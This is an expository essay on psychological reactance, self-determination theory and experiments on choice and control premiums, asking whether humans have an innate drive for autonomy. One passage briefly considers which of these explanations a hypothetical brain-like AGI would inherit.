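# Psychological Reactance, the Need for Autonomy and the Case for an Innate Human Autonomy Drive

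## What it means to say that humans have an innate drive for autonomy

People often resist orders and restrictions, and they tend to value choosing for themselves and being in control. Psychologists have studied these tendencies since the mid-twentieth century under names such as psychological reactance, the need for autonomy and perceived control. They disagree about where the tendencies come from. Some think humans are born with a motive for autonomy, much as they are born with hunger. Others think people come to like choice because it usually benefits them, or because families and cultures teach them to expect it.

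A sixteen-year-old whose parents forbid her to see a friend again may argue, slam a door, and find the friend more interesting than before. Most people would say that her parents have taken away some of her autonomy. But "autonomy" can mean at least five things, and a researcher who has measured one of them has not measured the others.

Before the order, she had the option of spending Saturday with this friend, with someone else or alone. She could have options without selecting among them if, for example, her parents left three friends on the list and decided each week which one she visited. *Choice* means having two or more options and selecting one oneself. People seem to value these two parts differently. *Born to Choose* (Leotti, Iyengar and Ochsner, 2010) cites a healthcare survey of 823 people in which 95.6% rated having choices as extremely important, while only 30.3% said the same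 of making them.

*Control* is the degree to which a person's actions change what happens. If the friend has moved abroad and stopped answering messages, the girl can choose to keep up the friendship, but her choice will make no difference. Control is also possible with hardly any choice. According to *Choice, control, and animal welfare* (2023), most research on control has studied this kind, testing whether a subject can start or stop something pleasant or unpleasant.

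Now suppose her parents have privately agreed to drop the ban after a month, and in the third week she writes them a long letter. When the ban ends, she thinks her letter ended it. She has *perceived control*, the belief that one's actions change what happens. In her case it is an *illusion of control*, because her parents had already decided the outcome. Lottery players who expect better luck from numbers they picked themselves have the same illusion. *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control* (Ly, Wang and colleagues, 2019) cites evidence that perceived control predicts behaviour better than actual control does.

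The last possible meaning is acting willingly and in line with one's own values, which is how self-determination theory defines *autonomy*. This does not require independence from others. If the girl comes to agree that the friend is dangerous and stays away for that reason, she acts autonomously even though she has one fewer option. She does not act autonomously if she sneaks out mainly to spite her parents. *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits* (Deci and Ryan, 2000) classes both compliance and defiance as ways of being controlled. The best-known theory of autonomy therefore treats defiance as a sign that a person lacks autonomy, even though defiance is the behaviour that looks most like a drive for it.

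Researchers often don't distinguish between these senses. Leotti and colleagues treat self-efficacy, the illusion of control and Deci and Ryan's autonomy as terms for largely the same phenomenon, and Ly and colleagues describe self-determination as the experience of choice. But in *Self-regulation and the problem of human autonomy* (2006), Ryan and Deci limit their claim that autonomy is universally valuable to the construct "understood in an exacting way". A pigeon's preference for two keys over one is evidence that it likes choice, but not evidence about autonomy in their sense.

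### Three research traditions

The American psychologist Jack Brehm published reactance theory in 1966, building on work on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding inconsistent beliefs. Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Tread on Me*, say the theory rests on two assumptions: people believe they have a set of free behaviours, and when something threatens or removes one of these, they often want it back. *Reactance* is the motivation to get it back, which people experience as anger and counter-argument. A behaviour counts as a freedom only if the person knows of it and feels capable of it. It is unclear whether Brehm thought any of this was innate. Rosenberg and colleagues say he suggested that freedom of choice may have evolutionary roots, since weighing options is probably adaptive. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* (2015) goes further and interprets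 the theory as assuming an innate desire for autonomy and independence. But the two assumptions could hold just as well if people learned all their freedoms and learned to mind losing them.

Self-determination theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed at the University of Rochester, makes the stronger claim that humans have three innate psychological needs: competence, relatedness and autonomy. Earlier psychologists had used the word "need" in different ways. In 1938 Henry Murray counted almost any motive as a need, including greed and self-abasement, and thought people acquired most needs. In 1943 the behaviourist Clark Hull defined needs as bodily deficits such as lack of food or water. Deci and Ryan agree with Hull that needs are innate and with Murray that they can be psychological. They define a *basic psychological need* as an experience that every human requires to do well,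 whether or not they say they want it. They compare it to a plant's need for water, which an observer can infer from what happens to the plant without it.

A need in this sense is not necessarily a *drive*, a motive that pushes behaviour toward some end. The body needs iodine, for example, but nobody feels a hunger for it. Deci and Ryan make this distinction explicitly. Children's play satisfies their need for competence, but they do not play in order to feel competent. A starving person thinks of little except food, whereas a person long deprived of autonomy may develop psychological defences and stop trying to get it. Evidence that people suffer without autonomy is therefore not enough to show that they have a drive for it.

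Work on perceived control usually starts from a 1959 paper by Robert White. Drive theorists at the time traced behaviour to hunger, thirst, sex and pain, but this did not explain some animal behaviour. *A History of Human Motivation Theories* (Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci, 2019) describes a 1930 study in which rats crossed an electrified grid just to reach an unfamiliar part of a maze. White proposed a separate innate motive to affect one's surroundings, which he called *effectance*. Harvard University's *Robert Winthrop White* contrasts his emphasis on competence with the psychoanalysts' emphasis on sex and aggression. Woodworth had already written of the "pleasure of being a cause" in 1918. Later researchers turned from what people want to what they believe. Julian Rotter studied whether people expect outcomes to depend on their own behaviour, Martin Seligman studied the passivity that follows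 uncontrollable events, and Albert Bandura studied self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can bring about a result. According to Ryan and colleagues, Bandura regarded motives as mostly learned. Researchers in this tradition therefore disagree about whether such motives are innate.

### Dedicated drive, derived preference, learned entitlement

The boldest explanation is that humans have a *dedicated drive* for autonomy, a motive that is genetically inherited and separate from other motives. Leotti and colleagues defend this kind of explanation for control and choice. They argue that the desire for control is innate, that natural selection favoured it because perceived control helps organisms cope with stress, and that choosing satisfies this need roughly as eating satisfies hunger. They accept that experience and culture change how much people want to exercise control in a given case.

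A *derived preference* is a liking for choice or control that comes from general learning and planning, because having options usually leads to better outcomes. Suppose a girl has two possible plans for Saturday, whose values to her are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If somebody else assigns her one at random, it is worth 1/2 on average. If she can see both values and takes the better one, she averages 2/3. A planner who can work this out will want the choice, even without valuing choice for its own sake.

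Learning can also produce a liking for choice without any calculation. In Hull's theory, as Ryan and colleagues explain it, a thing that regularly accompanies food or relief from pain becomes rewarding itself, a *secondary reinforcer*. Money is the standard example, and choice might be another. Hull also held that a secondary reinforcer loses its power unless the pairing recurs from time to time. If so, a learned preference for choice should fade where choosing never brings a reward, while a dedicated drive should persist. But people and animals come to the laboratory after a lifetime in which choosing did bring rewards, and an hour of trials may not undo that learning. Humans and animals often prefer a choice even when it brings no better reward, and Leotti and colleagues take this to mean that choice is rewarding in itself. It may be, but it may have become so through learning. *Intrinsic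 motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes* (2023) says more cautiously that opportunities to choose appear to "possess or acquire value", and adds that subjects might choose out of curiosity or to explore what the options yield.

A *learned entitlement* is a belief, taught by family or culture, that certain choices are one's own to make. In a household where parents have always picked their children's companions, the order about the friend doesn't take away a choice the girl thought was hers. *Formalizing the fundamental Faustian bargain* (2022) notes that people value control over decisions, especially in Western cultures, and that societies exist because individuals give up some choice in exchange for security. The cultural difference fits learned entitlement well. People's willingness to give up choice for security is weaker evidence, since people also go hungry for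 money or for a cause, and this doesn't show that hunger is learned.

All three explanations can apply to the same slammed door. Her anger might be an innate reaction, her upbringing might have taught her that she has the right to choose her friends, and she might feel a loss because she realistically expects duller Saturdays. Ly and colleagues propose a mixture of this kind, in which choice has some inherent appeal and good outcomes then strengthen the preference for it. In *Rebels for a Reason*, Schumpe and Leander (2025) explain the forbidden friend's new attraction by general processes that link goals to the means of reaching them, with autonomy and control as likely needs at the top of the goal hierarchy. These processes would work the same way whether the needs were innate or learned.

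People may also have an innate reaction that is not specific to autonomy. A toddler may rage as hard at a stuck drawer as at a parent who holds her hand back. If a general anger at being blocked from a goal explains both reactions, then part of the response is innate, but there is still no dedicated drive for autonomy.

### What "innate" means and how to test for it

A trait is innate when an organism develops it without learning it. The organism still needs food, warmth and often some stimulation, but experience does not supply the trait's content. An innate trait can appear well after birth, as beards do at puberty, and it can be changeable. Leotti and colleagues expressly decline to claim that the preference for control is unchangeable. A claim of innateness must also specify what is innate. For example, anger at losing a freedom could be innate even if each person learns everything that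 counts as a freedom.

Five kinds of evidence bear on whether a response is innate.

The earlier a trait appears, the less time there has been to learn it. Leotti and colleagues cite an experiment in which four-month-olds learned that their own action brought a reward, then became upset when the experimenters broke the link, even though rewards kept coming. Babies that young can't have been taught to value personal freedom, but they can learn from consequences, as these babies had just done. Late appearance would not rule out innateness either, since beards are innate but don't grow until puberty.

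If a child objects to control though nobody has modelled or praised objecting, that is evidence against learned entitlement. But the child could still have learned to object from experience, just as children learn without being taught that dropped cups fall. A cleaner test would be to raise an animal whose choices never mattered and see whether it sought choice anyway. Researchers cannot do this to children, and in animals such an upbringing has many other effects. Ly and colleagues report that young monkeys that received rewards regardless of what they did were later more anxious and explored less in new situations.

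Pigeons and monkeys prefer having a choice to having none, and human culture cannot explain their preference. But they also learn from reward, as humans do, so the shared preference may come from that way of learning rather than from an innate drive for autonomy. If a closely related species lacked the preference, the drive might still have evolved in humans alone.

If a drive for autonomy appears in every culture, the teaching of any one culture can't explain it, but people could still learn it from experiences common to all environments, as they learn that fire burns. Differences between cultures are also ambiguous evidence. Leotti and colleagues accept that cultures may vary in which matters they treat as personal, and maintain that exercising choice strengthens the sense of agency everywhere. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the claim harder to refute, so researchers who compare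 cultures need to state in advance what would count as not finding the drive.

The strongest evidence would be a specific mechanism, ideally a circuit that responds to the loss of choice or control itself, that develops without relevant experience, and whose removal abolishes the response but leaves other motives intact. Leotti and colleagues point to a network joining the prefrontal cortex with the striatum, a region deep in the forebrain that helps process reward. Activity there suggests that a person values the choice. It does not show whether they value it innately, because the striatum also responds to money, which people learn to value.

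Most of this evidence bears on learned entitlement and hardly at all on derived preference, because learning from consequences begins in infancy, requires no teacher, and occurs in every culture and many species. Leotti and colleagues infer that the desire for control is innate partly because it appears before children can absorb cultural values about autonomy. This counts against social learning, the alternative they name, but not against derived preference.

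Heritability cannot serve as a sixth test, because it measures only how much of the variation among people in a population is due to genetic differences. Genes give humans five fingers on each hand, yet the heritability of finger number is low because accidents cause much of the variation. In a society where only women wear earrings, wearing them is highly heritable because wearers and non-wearers differ by a chromosome, but nobody is born with a drive to wear earrings. A twin study can show that genes help explain why one teenager has more *trait reactance* (a lasting tendency to see threats to freedom and react against them) than another. It cannot show whether humans have an autonomy drive, because the heritability of such a drive would be zero if it were genetically identical in everyone.

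### Circuits that learn and circuits that the genome specifies

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, divides the brain into a *learning subsystem* and a *steering subsystem*, which helps apply these explanations to machines. An essay in the magazine *Asterisk* describes the learning subsystem, mainly the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, as starting life with little useful in it and learning from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, has reactions that the genome largely specifies, and it supplies the innate reflexes and the reward signals that shape what the learning subsystem learns. The essay calls the theory far from validated in its details, and even the steering subsystem changes somewhat over a lifetime. Under this theory, what a *brain-like AGI* (a hypothetical artificial general intelligence with learning and motivation mechanisms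 similar to those of the human brain) would inherit depends on which explanation is right. A dedicated drive would have to rest on some reaction in the steering subsystem, and the machine would have it only if its designers copied that reaction, knowingly or not. A derived preference needs no circuit of its own, so any machine that learned and planned as the cortex and striatum do would come to like having options wherever they were useful. Learned entitlement would depend on what people taught the machine about which decisions were its own, and on whether it had copied enough of the human social instincts to care.

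## Laboratory experiments on restricting choice

Researchers divide Brehm's theory into four steps. The sixteen-year-old believes she may choose her friends, her parents remove this freedom or threaten it by making it harder to use, she feels reactance, and she tries to get the freedom back. The threat doesn't have to be hostile. *Don't Tread on Me* cites evidence that a favour can arouse reactance when people feel pressure to return it, and that people can feel reactance when they see someone else lose a freedom.

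She can restore the freedom most directly by meeting the friend anyway, which researchers call a *boomerang effect*. In a 1991 experiment by Bensley and Wu, forceful messages against drinking increased college students' drinking more than mild ones did. She can also restore it indirectly by doing something similar, or by encouraging her brother to see a friend their parents dislike. She can attack the source and call her parents tyrants. Or she may do nothing visible and just want the friend's company more. Because so many responses count as restoration, an experimenter who looks for all of them will often find one, so experiments that specify the response in advance are better evidence.

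Brehm expected reactance to be stronger when the freedom matters more, so taking a food away from hungry people should provoke them more if they have nothing else to eat. Few researchers have tested this. He also expected more reactance when a larger share of a person's freedoms is at stake, so losing one friend out of two should provoke more reactance than losing one out of twenty. An experiment in 1970 supported this, another in 1975 did not, and there has been little work since. There is much better evidence that harsher threats produce more reactance and that people resist more when they can tell somebody is trying to persuade them.

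The missing evidence on importance would have helped test whether people have a dedicated drive for autonomy. If people like options only for what the options bring them, they should hardly mind losing one they didn't need, but a dedicated drive could make them mind anyway.

### The missing record and the lavatory signs

Brehm, Stires and colleagues (1966), in *The attractiveness of an eliminated choice alternative*, came close to testing this. Students rated four phonograph records and expected to receive one at a second session. Some expected to choose it themselves, and others expected the experimenters to choose it. At the second session they learned that the record they had ranked third was unavailable. Only the students who had expected to choose now found that record more attractive than before.

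Both groups lost the same record, so scarcity alone can't explain the result. The value of the lost option can't explain it either, because a student who can still have her first or second choice loses almost nothing when the third disappears. The experiment therefore counts against the simplest kind of derived preference, in which a person works out each time what each option is worth. It doesn't rule out habit, since people who have often been worse off after losing options may come to mind losing any option, much as someone who grew up poor may hate throwing things away.

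Mazis (1975) objected that the students had lost no important freedom and might have guessed what the experimenters hoped to find. Students who are told that one record is missing and then asked for new ratings can easily guess that the experimenter is interested in their rating of the missing record.

In 1976 James Pennebaker and Deborah Yates Sanders put up signs against graffiti in university lavatories (18 of them, according to MediaCat's *Bridging the chasm*). According to Macmillan's *12.2 Social Influence*, one sign read "Please don't write on these walls" and another "Do not write on these walls under any circumstances". Two weeks later there was more graffiti where the sign was harsher, and the people writing it were probably not trying to please an experimenter. The textbook attributes the difference to students resenting the threatening tone and writing on the walls to prove that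 they could.

According to the textbook, the graffiti was on the walls, but according to the original paper's abstract, it was on the signs. The difference matters because someone who writes on a rude sign may only be replying to it. The theory also requires that students already believed they were free to write on lavatory walls, and it is doubtful that many did.

Later experimenters mostly used persuasive messages. One group reads that they "must" do something, and another reads that they could "perhaps" consider it. Some of these messages differ in more than how much they threaten freedom. Crano and colleagues compared anti-drug advertisements containing lines such as "Only complete idiots would do drugs" with others containing lines such as "It's your health, your body, your brain". Adolescents who saw the second kind reported less intention to use cannabis. But the first line is an insult,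 which a reader could resent without caring about freedom.

A better test is to keep a forceful message unchanged and add a postscript telling readers that the choice is theirs. Miller and colleagues found in 2007 that such a postscript made a health appeal less threatening. Since the wording was still forceful, readers were probably responding to what the message implied about their freedom. But the postscript may also have worked by sounding polite. Other researchers have found that it can fail or backfire when it is very short or follows a gentle message.

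### Measuring reactance

Brehm thought nobody could measure reactance directly. For decades researchers inferred it from its supposed effects, such as a higher rating for a record that was no longer available. When an experiment failed to find such an effect, it was hard to tell whether people had felt no reactance or had expressed it in some other way.

In 2005 Dillard and Shen tested four models of how anger and negative thoughts might make up reactance. The *intertwined model*, in which the two are so mixed that they indicate a single state, fit best. Researchers who use it typically measure anger by asking people how irritated, angry, annoyed and aggravated they feel. To measure negative thoughts, they may ask people to write down their thoughts and have coders pick out the objections, or use a questionnaire. Sittenthaler, Steindl and Jonas (2015), in *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions*,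 note that a later meta-analysis of 20 studies also favoured this model.

Dillard and Shen built their measure for studies of persuasion. Sittenthaler, Traut-Mattausch and colleagues (2015), in *Salzburger State Reactance Scale (SSR Scale)*, developed a questionnaire for a wider range of situations. Its ten items cover the experience of reactance, aggressive intentions and negative attitudes. One item measures how far the person sees an event as a restriction of freedom.

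Neither measure is very specific to reactance. A driver who is annoyed at being stuck behind a fallen tree and thinks bitterly about the council would score high on anger and negative thoughts. The Salzburg item about freedom is more specific, but it measures whether people noticed a restriction, which in Brehm's theory is the cause of reactance. Schumpe and Leander complain that the standard measures consist of emotions and thoughts. Brehm defined reactance as a motivation, but that part of the theory has remained largely an assumption.

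These measures at least let researchers compare results across studies. In *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), Li and Shi pooled 146 results from 33 studies published between 2005 and 2024. Wording that threatened freedom produced more reactance than milder wording (r = .20). The correlation was .21 for anger and .17 for negative thoughts.

A correlation of .20 is easier to picture as a difference between two groups. If the groups are equally large, the difference between their averages in standard deviations is

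d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.40 / 0.98 ≈ 0.41.

If the scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, a randomly chosen person who read the threatening message shows more reactance than a randomly chosen person who read the mild one with probability Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This comes to Φ(0.29), or about 61%, compared with 50% if the wording made no difference.

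Readers who were angrier were less persuaded (r = −.23), as were readers with more negative thoughts (r = −.18). Part of this may have nothing to do with freedom, since people who already disagree with a message are likely both to get angry at it and to reject it. Even if anger caused all of the correlation, threatening language would reduce persuasion only slightly by way of anger (.21 × −.23 ≈ −.05). If one random reader saw the threatening message and another saw the comparison message, the first would be the less persuaded of the two about 53% of the time. A bossy message usually irritates readers a little and doesn't produce the boomerang effect, which is still the best-known prediction of Brehm's book.

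The effect seems to depend on the kind of wording. Li and Shi found no significant difference in reactance between messages about the benefits of complying and messages about the disadvantages of not complying (r = −.02). Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Words that trigger*, pooled 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants, and their findings also generally agreed with the theory. The results varied between studies more than chance would explain, and some of this variation was associated with the participants' age and gender and the type of sample. The two meta-analyses probably share many experiments, so the second is only partly independent confirmation.

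### When people accept a restriction

People do not react against every restriction. If a ban is certain and permanent, they may persuade themselves that it is good, which psychologists call *rationalisation*. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons studied this in 2012 with a ban on using mobile phones while driving. *Turning Restriction Into Change* (Uhl-Haedicke, Klackl and colleagues, 2019) reports that people who believed the ban would definitely come into force judged phone use at the wheel more harshly than people who did not.

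Brehm's later theory of motivation, *energization theory*, offers an explanation. It holds that how hard people try depends on how important a goal is and how difficult it is to reach. They make little effort when success is easy, more as it becomes harder, and almost none once it looks impossible. The girl doesn't need to fight if her parents ban the friend but never check, and fighting is useless if they send her to a boarding school abroad. Reactance should be strongest between these extremes. In line with this, Sittenthaler and colleagues cite studies in which a threat made people angry when they expected to be able to do something about it, and depressed when they didn't.

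The missing record doesn't fit this explanation easily, because the students wanted it more even though they couldn't get it back. Perhaps people keep wanting something for a while after they stop trying to get it, or perhaps the students thought the record might still turn up. Reactance and rationalisation predict opposite changes in attitude, so researchers who don't specify beforehand which one they expect can explain either result.

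Hunger does not depend on the chance of success in this way. A person in a lifeboat without food stays hungry. If people stop minding a lost freedom once they can't recover it, reactance resembles anger more than hunger. Anger also seems to move people to act mainly when they have a chance to resolve whatever provoked it. Reactance could still be innate, since anger probably is, but it would not be a constant appetite for autonomy.

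A good reason for a restriction seems to delay the reaction without preventing it. Sittenthaler, Steindl and Jonas asked 57 students in Salzburg to imagine telephoning about a flat. In one version the landlord refused to rent to a student and hung up. In another he also refused, but apologised and explained that he had had bad experiences with student tenants. In a third the student got the flat. The two groups that were refused averaged 3.84 and 3.78 on a five-point scale of reactance, and the group that got the flat averaged 2.19. Anger showed the same pattern.

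The students' heart rates differed, however. While reading, those whose landlord gave no reason averaged 3.5 beats a minute above their resting rate, compared with 1.3 for those who got an explanation and 0.5 for those who got the flat. By the time the students answered the questionnaire, both refused groups were almost 4 beats above their resting rate, though their difference from the group that got the flat narrowly missed statistical significance. The experimenters suggest that people who are given a reason begin by thinking it over and arguing against it. They add that the students given a reason had more information to take in, and that nobody asked whether they found the reason legitimate. A more serious problem is that the comparison group got the flat. The other students lost the flat as well as a freedom, so ordinary disappointment could account for much of their anger.

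Feeling uncertain may also weaken reactance. Rosenberg and Siegel tested this in 2021, building on Erich Fromm's ideas about why people flee from freedom. According to the summary of their results in *Don't Tread on Me*, people who felt safe and certain beforehand reacted most strongly to a controlling message. Among people who felt uncertain, a controlling message produced no more reactance than a supportive one. People may look for guidance when they feel lost, which fits both an innate drive that competes with a wish for safety and a learned preference that people apply where it is useful.

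An order does not always measurably increase reactance. Uhl-Haedicke and colleagues told 109 students about a university programme of tasks such as collecting rubbish and cleaning the pond. Some students thought taking part was voluntary, and others thought it was compulsory, either permanently or for a six-month trial. On a five-point scale, reactance averaged 2.13 in the voluntary group and 2.28 and 2.51 in the two compulsory groups, differences that could easily be due to chance. In a second study with 65 students, compulsion did raise reactance, from 1.64 to 2.21.

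The first study also found that, after a film about ocean pollution, students who cared strongly about the environment rated the tasks more highly when they were compulsory, while students who cared less rated them lower. This fits autonomy in Deci and Ryan's sense, in which people can willingly do what they are told if they already believe in it, better than the idea that humans simply dislike orders.

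Gender may also matter. *The Effect of Objective Self Awareness on Compliance in a Reactance Situation*, a 1978 paper, used a procedure like one that Brehm and Sensenig had used to study attempts to take over another person's choice. Men tended to show the usual pattern of resistance, while women complied more when the threat was high. Whether such a difference is innate or learned, it makes it risky to treat any one experiment's average as how people in general respond.

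### Reactance as ordinary goal pursuit

Brehm named a motivational state but didn't explain in much detail how it makes a forbidden thing attractive. Steindl, Jonas and colleagues were among the reviewers who asked for such an explanation, in *Understanding Psychological Reactance* (2015). Schumpe and Leander offer one that involves no process specific to freedom.

They start from *goal systems theory*, which treats goals and the means of reaching them as a network in memory. The stronger the link between a means and a goal, the more useful the means seems for that goal. A means has limited strength to divide among its links, so if ice cream serves both enjoyment and sociability, it seems less useful for each than if it served only one. A negative link has the opposite effect, so if ice cream harms a diet, it seems a better way to enjoy oneself. A means that serves one goal and harms another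 is called *counterfinal*. Drugs at a party are counterfinal for a teenager who wants both to have fun and to obey her parents, and the theory predicts that her parents' rule against drugs makes them look more fun.

The theory also predicts that an alternative route to the same goal makes a forbidden act less attractive. Shen found in 2015 that a threatening message about skin cancer aroused less reactance when it offered two ways to comply, sunscreen or protective clothing, than when it offered one. In an experiment by Schumpe and colleagues, environmental activists watched a video of a violent protest group. Those who also saw peaceful forms of protest liked the group less and had less intention of joining it. This experiment did not measure reactance, so it is better evidence for the general theory than for its application to lost freedoms.

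In 2020, Schumpe, Bélanger and Nisa let some people give their opinion of one object, a decoy, before judging an advertised product. These people reported less reactance to the product and liked it more than people who had no chance to give an opinion first. This would make sense if people wanted something more general than the particular freedom the advertisement threatened, such as a sense of making up their own minds, and could temporarily satisfy that want elsewhere. In this respect reactance looks like an appetite, unlike in the studies of permanent bans. But people may have just vented their irritation on the decoy. An earlier finding that a weak message can make the next one more persuasive also suggests a simpler explanation.

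Siegel and Rosenberg propose that a first threat can make people more sensitive to a second, which they call a *reactive spiral*. This seems to contradict the decoy effect, but both could occur if the reaction to the second threat depends on whether people were able to respond to the first. An employee who tells her manager what she thinks of the first new rule may take the second calmly, while one who had to keep quiet may lose her temper.

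Schumpe and Leander conclude that people experiencing reactance have a distinctive goal but pursue it in the ordinary way. If so, a dedicated drive isn't needed to explain why forbidden things become attractive, since the same process would make ice cream more attractive to a dieter. Their account doesn't establish whether the goal at the top of the network, autonomy or control, is innate or learned.

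The missing record is also a problem for the counterfinality account, which requires that the option harm a second goal. It is hard to see what goal a student would have harmed by taking her third-favourite record, which nobody had forbidden. Her interest in it makes more sense if she valued having the full choice the experimenters had promised. A dedicated drive could explain why, but so could a habit of keeping options open or annoyance at a broken promise.

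### What adult subjects cannot show about innateness

Another experiment of the same kind would not settle whether reactance is innate, because the participants would again be adults who have had a lifetime of choices and upbringing. Randomly assigning them messages can show what provokes people who already react to lost freedoms, but not how they came to react that way, because experimenters cannot randomly assign upbringing. Other researchers have studied how two-year-olds respond to a barrier, and children that young have had much less time to learn such reactions.

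Most of the participants were also students, and many were women (41 of the 57 in the landlord experiment and 78 of the 109 in the first study of the university programme). Students are used to having a say in what they do, and many come from cultures that admire independence. People elsewhere may react differently to the same restriction.

The record experiment shows how quickly people can learn that something is their choice. The students had no claim to any of the records until the experimenters told them they could pick one. Their reaction fits an innate anger at losing learned freedoms, but they could equally have learned long ago to object when someone breaks a promise.

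The students' heart rates rose while they were still reading about the landlord who hung up, but the speed of this reaction doesn't show that it was innate. The story was about renting a flat and was written in German, so the reaction depended on things the students had learned: the language, what a landlord is, and that hanging up on someone is rude.

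## Experiments on what people give up to choose or to stay in control

People sometimes get angry about losing an option they would not have paid anything to keep. To measure how much people want choice and control, economists and psychologists offer them one arrangement that pays more and another that lets them decide, and see how much money they turn down. If people like deciding only because it gets them better results, they should turn down nothing in experiments where deciding doesn't improve their results. Any money they still give up needs another explanation, such as a dedicated drive or a long-standing habit of choosing.

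### Choice that brings no better results

In the *two-stage task*, which became popular through work on rats, a person first picks a "free" or a "forced" symbol. The free symbol lets her select either of two pictures, while the forced symbol makes her select the one the computer marks. Each picture gives a reward with a fixed probability, which she has learned in training. Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes*, gave this task to 58 adults. People took the free option in 64% of trials, even though the better free picture gave a reward exactly as often as the forced one.

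They might have done so without liking choice itself, because they were curious about the pictures or wanted variety. People also tend to think better of something after choosing it over a close rival, which would make the free option look better than it was. A statistical error could have the same effect. Suppose both free pictures pay half the time, but luck has made one seem to pay 45% of the time and the other 55%. Someone who plans to take the better-looking picture will value the free option at 55%. The forced option has only one picture, so overestimates and underestimates cancel out on average.

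One condition rules out most of these explanations. In it, one free picture always gave a reward, the other never did, and the forced picture always did. People had nothing left to learn about the pictures, the two free pictures differed greatly in value, and luck could not distort anyone's estimates. Choosing the free option could only reduce their chance of winning, because they might pick the wrong picture by accident or misremember which one was rewarded. They won 98.9% of the time after choosing free and 100% after choosing forced, yet they chose the free option in 66% of trials.

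A person who worked out what each option was worth would not have done this, so the result, like the missing record, is evidence against the simplest kind of derived preference. It is much weaker evidence against habit, because the test lasted only about 50 trials per condition and people's free choices kept earning rewards.

In a second experiment with 36 people, the better free picture paid 75% of the time in every block, while the forced picture paid more in some blocks than in others.

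| Forced picture pays | Trials in which people chose "free" |
|---|---|
| 75% | 68% |
| 85% | 49% |
| 95% | 39% |

On average, people would have been indifferent at about 88%, which is 17% higher than the free option's reward rate. Their estimates of the odds were fairly accurate. But the rewards were pictures of a green euro sign, none of which was worth a particular sum. People had been told that 10 of their 40 euros depended on doing the task correctly, but everyone received the full amount at the end. Munuera and colleagues accept that paying real money for each success might eventually eliminate the preference for the free option.

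The same 36 people also took part in an experiment that separated choice from control. After a person selected a picture, the computer swapped it for the other one in 0%, 15% or 30% of trials, depending on the block. All the pictures paid equally often, so nobody could affect their winnings. People took the free option in 69% of trials when there were no swaps, and this fell by 5.4 percentage points at the highest swap rate, a difference that could be due to chance. If people wanted choice only for the control it gave them, the rate should have fallen more as swaps became more common. Frequent swaps did make people slower to return to the free option once they had left it.

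After a swap, people tended to repeat their previous choice whether or not it had just been rewarded. Munuera and colleagues suggest that they were trying to keep control. But someone who simply ignored the confusing trials would have behaved the same way.

### The control premium

A *control premium* is the amount of money a person gives up to decide an outcome for herself. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, measured it with a quiz. Participants could bet either that they would answer one question correctly or that a partner would answer a different one correctly. They had already estimated the chance of each. Given those estimates, people who cared only about money would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time, but the participants did so 64.9% of the time. The average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of expected earnings.

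Participants differed widely around this average. In an earlier version of the paper, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) report that the most common premium was zero. Somewhat more than a quarter of participants had a positive premium, and a few preferred to bet on their partner even at a cost. Participants could also have a practical reason to bet on themselves. They estimated their chances before they knew about the bets, and someone who expects to try harder with $20 at stake has a better chance than she estimated.

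*The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) reports an experiment in which effort could not improve people's choices. Fifty participants saw pairs of shapes and tried to pick the one that won £10. The experimenters told them to look for the rules, "if any". There were none, so everyone was right half the time and a choice was worth £5 on average. Participants could then hand each choice to an automated adviser whose success rate and fee they knew, and they owed the fee only if the adviser was right.

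Take an adviser that is right 90% of the time and charges £1. Using it is worth

0.9 × (£10 − £1) = £8.10,

compared with £5 for choosing alone. Even so, the average participant would have turned this adviser down about half the time, because the point of indifference was £8.15. The control premium is therefore

£8.15 − £5.00 = £3.15.

Overconfidence explains some of this. Participants thought they picked the right shape 56.7% of the time, which would make their own choices worth £5.67. That leaves a premium of about £2.50.

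The premium was at least as large when the aim was to avoid losing £10, so people did not hand over unpleasant choices to escape regret. They couldn't have been choosing to get information either, because the experimenters no longer told them which shapes had won. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also argue that people knew what control was costing them, because they estimated quite accurately how often they had made the right decision about delegating. But people can know that about three-quarters of their decisions were right without knowing which ones were wrong.

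The sums were also smaller than they look. Participants received the average of ten trials drawn at random from 120, so giving up £3.15 in one trial lowered their expected pay by £3.15 / 120, or less than 3 pence. Some people might pay that much just to have something to do. Ashby, Rakow and Yechiam (2017) report in *‘Tis better to choose and lose than to never choose at all* that people who could either gamble or take a guaranteed payoff of zero were drawn to gambling even when it lost them money on average. They interpret this as a preference for agency, but boredom could have the same effect.

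### Decision rights

If people pay the control premium only as a few pence for entertainment, it should stay about the same when more money is at stake. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) tested this in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* with a game between a "principal" and an "agent". The principal starts with the right to run a project and can keep that right or hand it to the agent. Whoever runs the project picks one of two versions and decides how much effort to put in. More effort makes success more likely but costs the person in charge more.

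In one round, success pays the principal 180 points under the version she prefers and 140 under the one the agent prefers, and failure pays her 100. If she keeps the right, her best effort level is 40, which gives a 40% chance of success and costs her 16 points. On average she gets

0.4 × 180 + 0.6 × 100 − 16 = 116.

If the agent puts in the same effort on his preferred version, she pays no cost and gets

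0.4 × 140 + 0.6 × 100 = 116.

The principal has to name the lowest effort for which she would hand over the right. If she cared only about average points, she would name 40. If she names 80, she will hand it over only when doing so is worth at least 132 points, 16 more than she gets by keeping it.

A principal might demand more for other reasons, such as a dislike of risk. The experimenters therefore turned each principal's decisions into pairs of gambles, one with the payoffs of keeping the right and one with the payoffs of handing it over. They presented these later, without mentioning the game, and asked what guaranteed sum each gamble was worth to her. On average, the 69 principals valued the gambles from handing over 16.7% more, although they had treated the two as equally good in the game (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013, working paper). The difference was what they had been willing to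 give up to stay in charge, and 83% had given up something.

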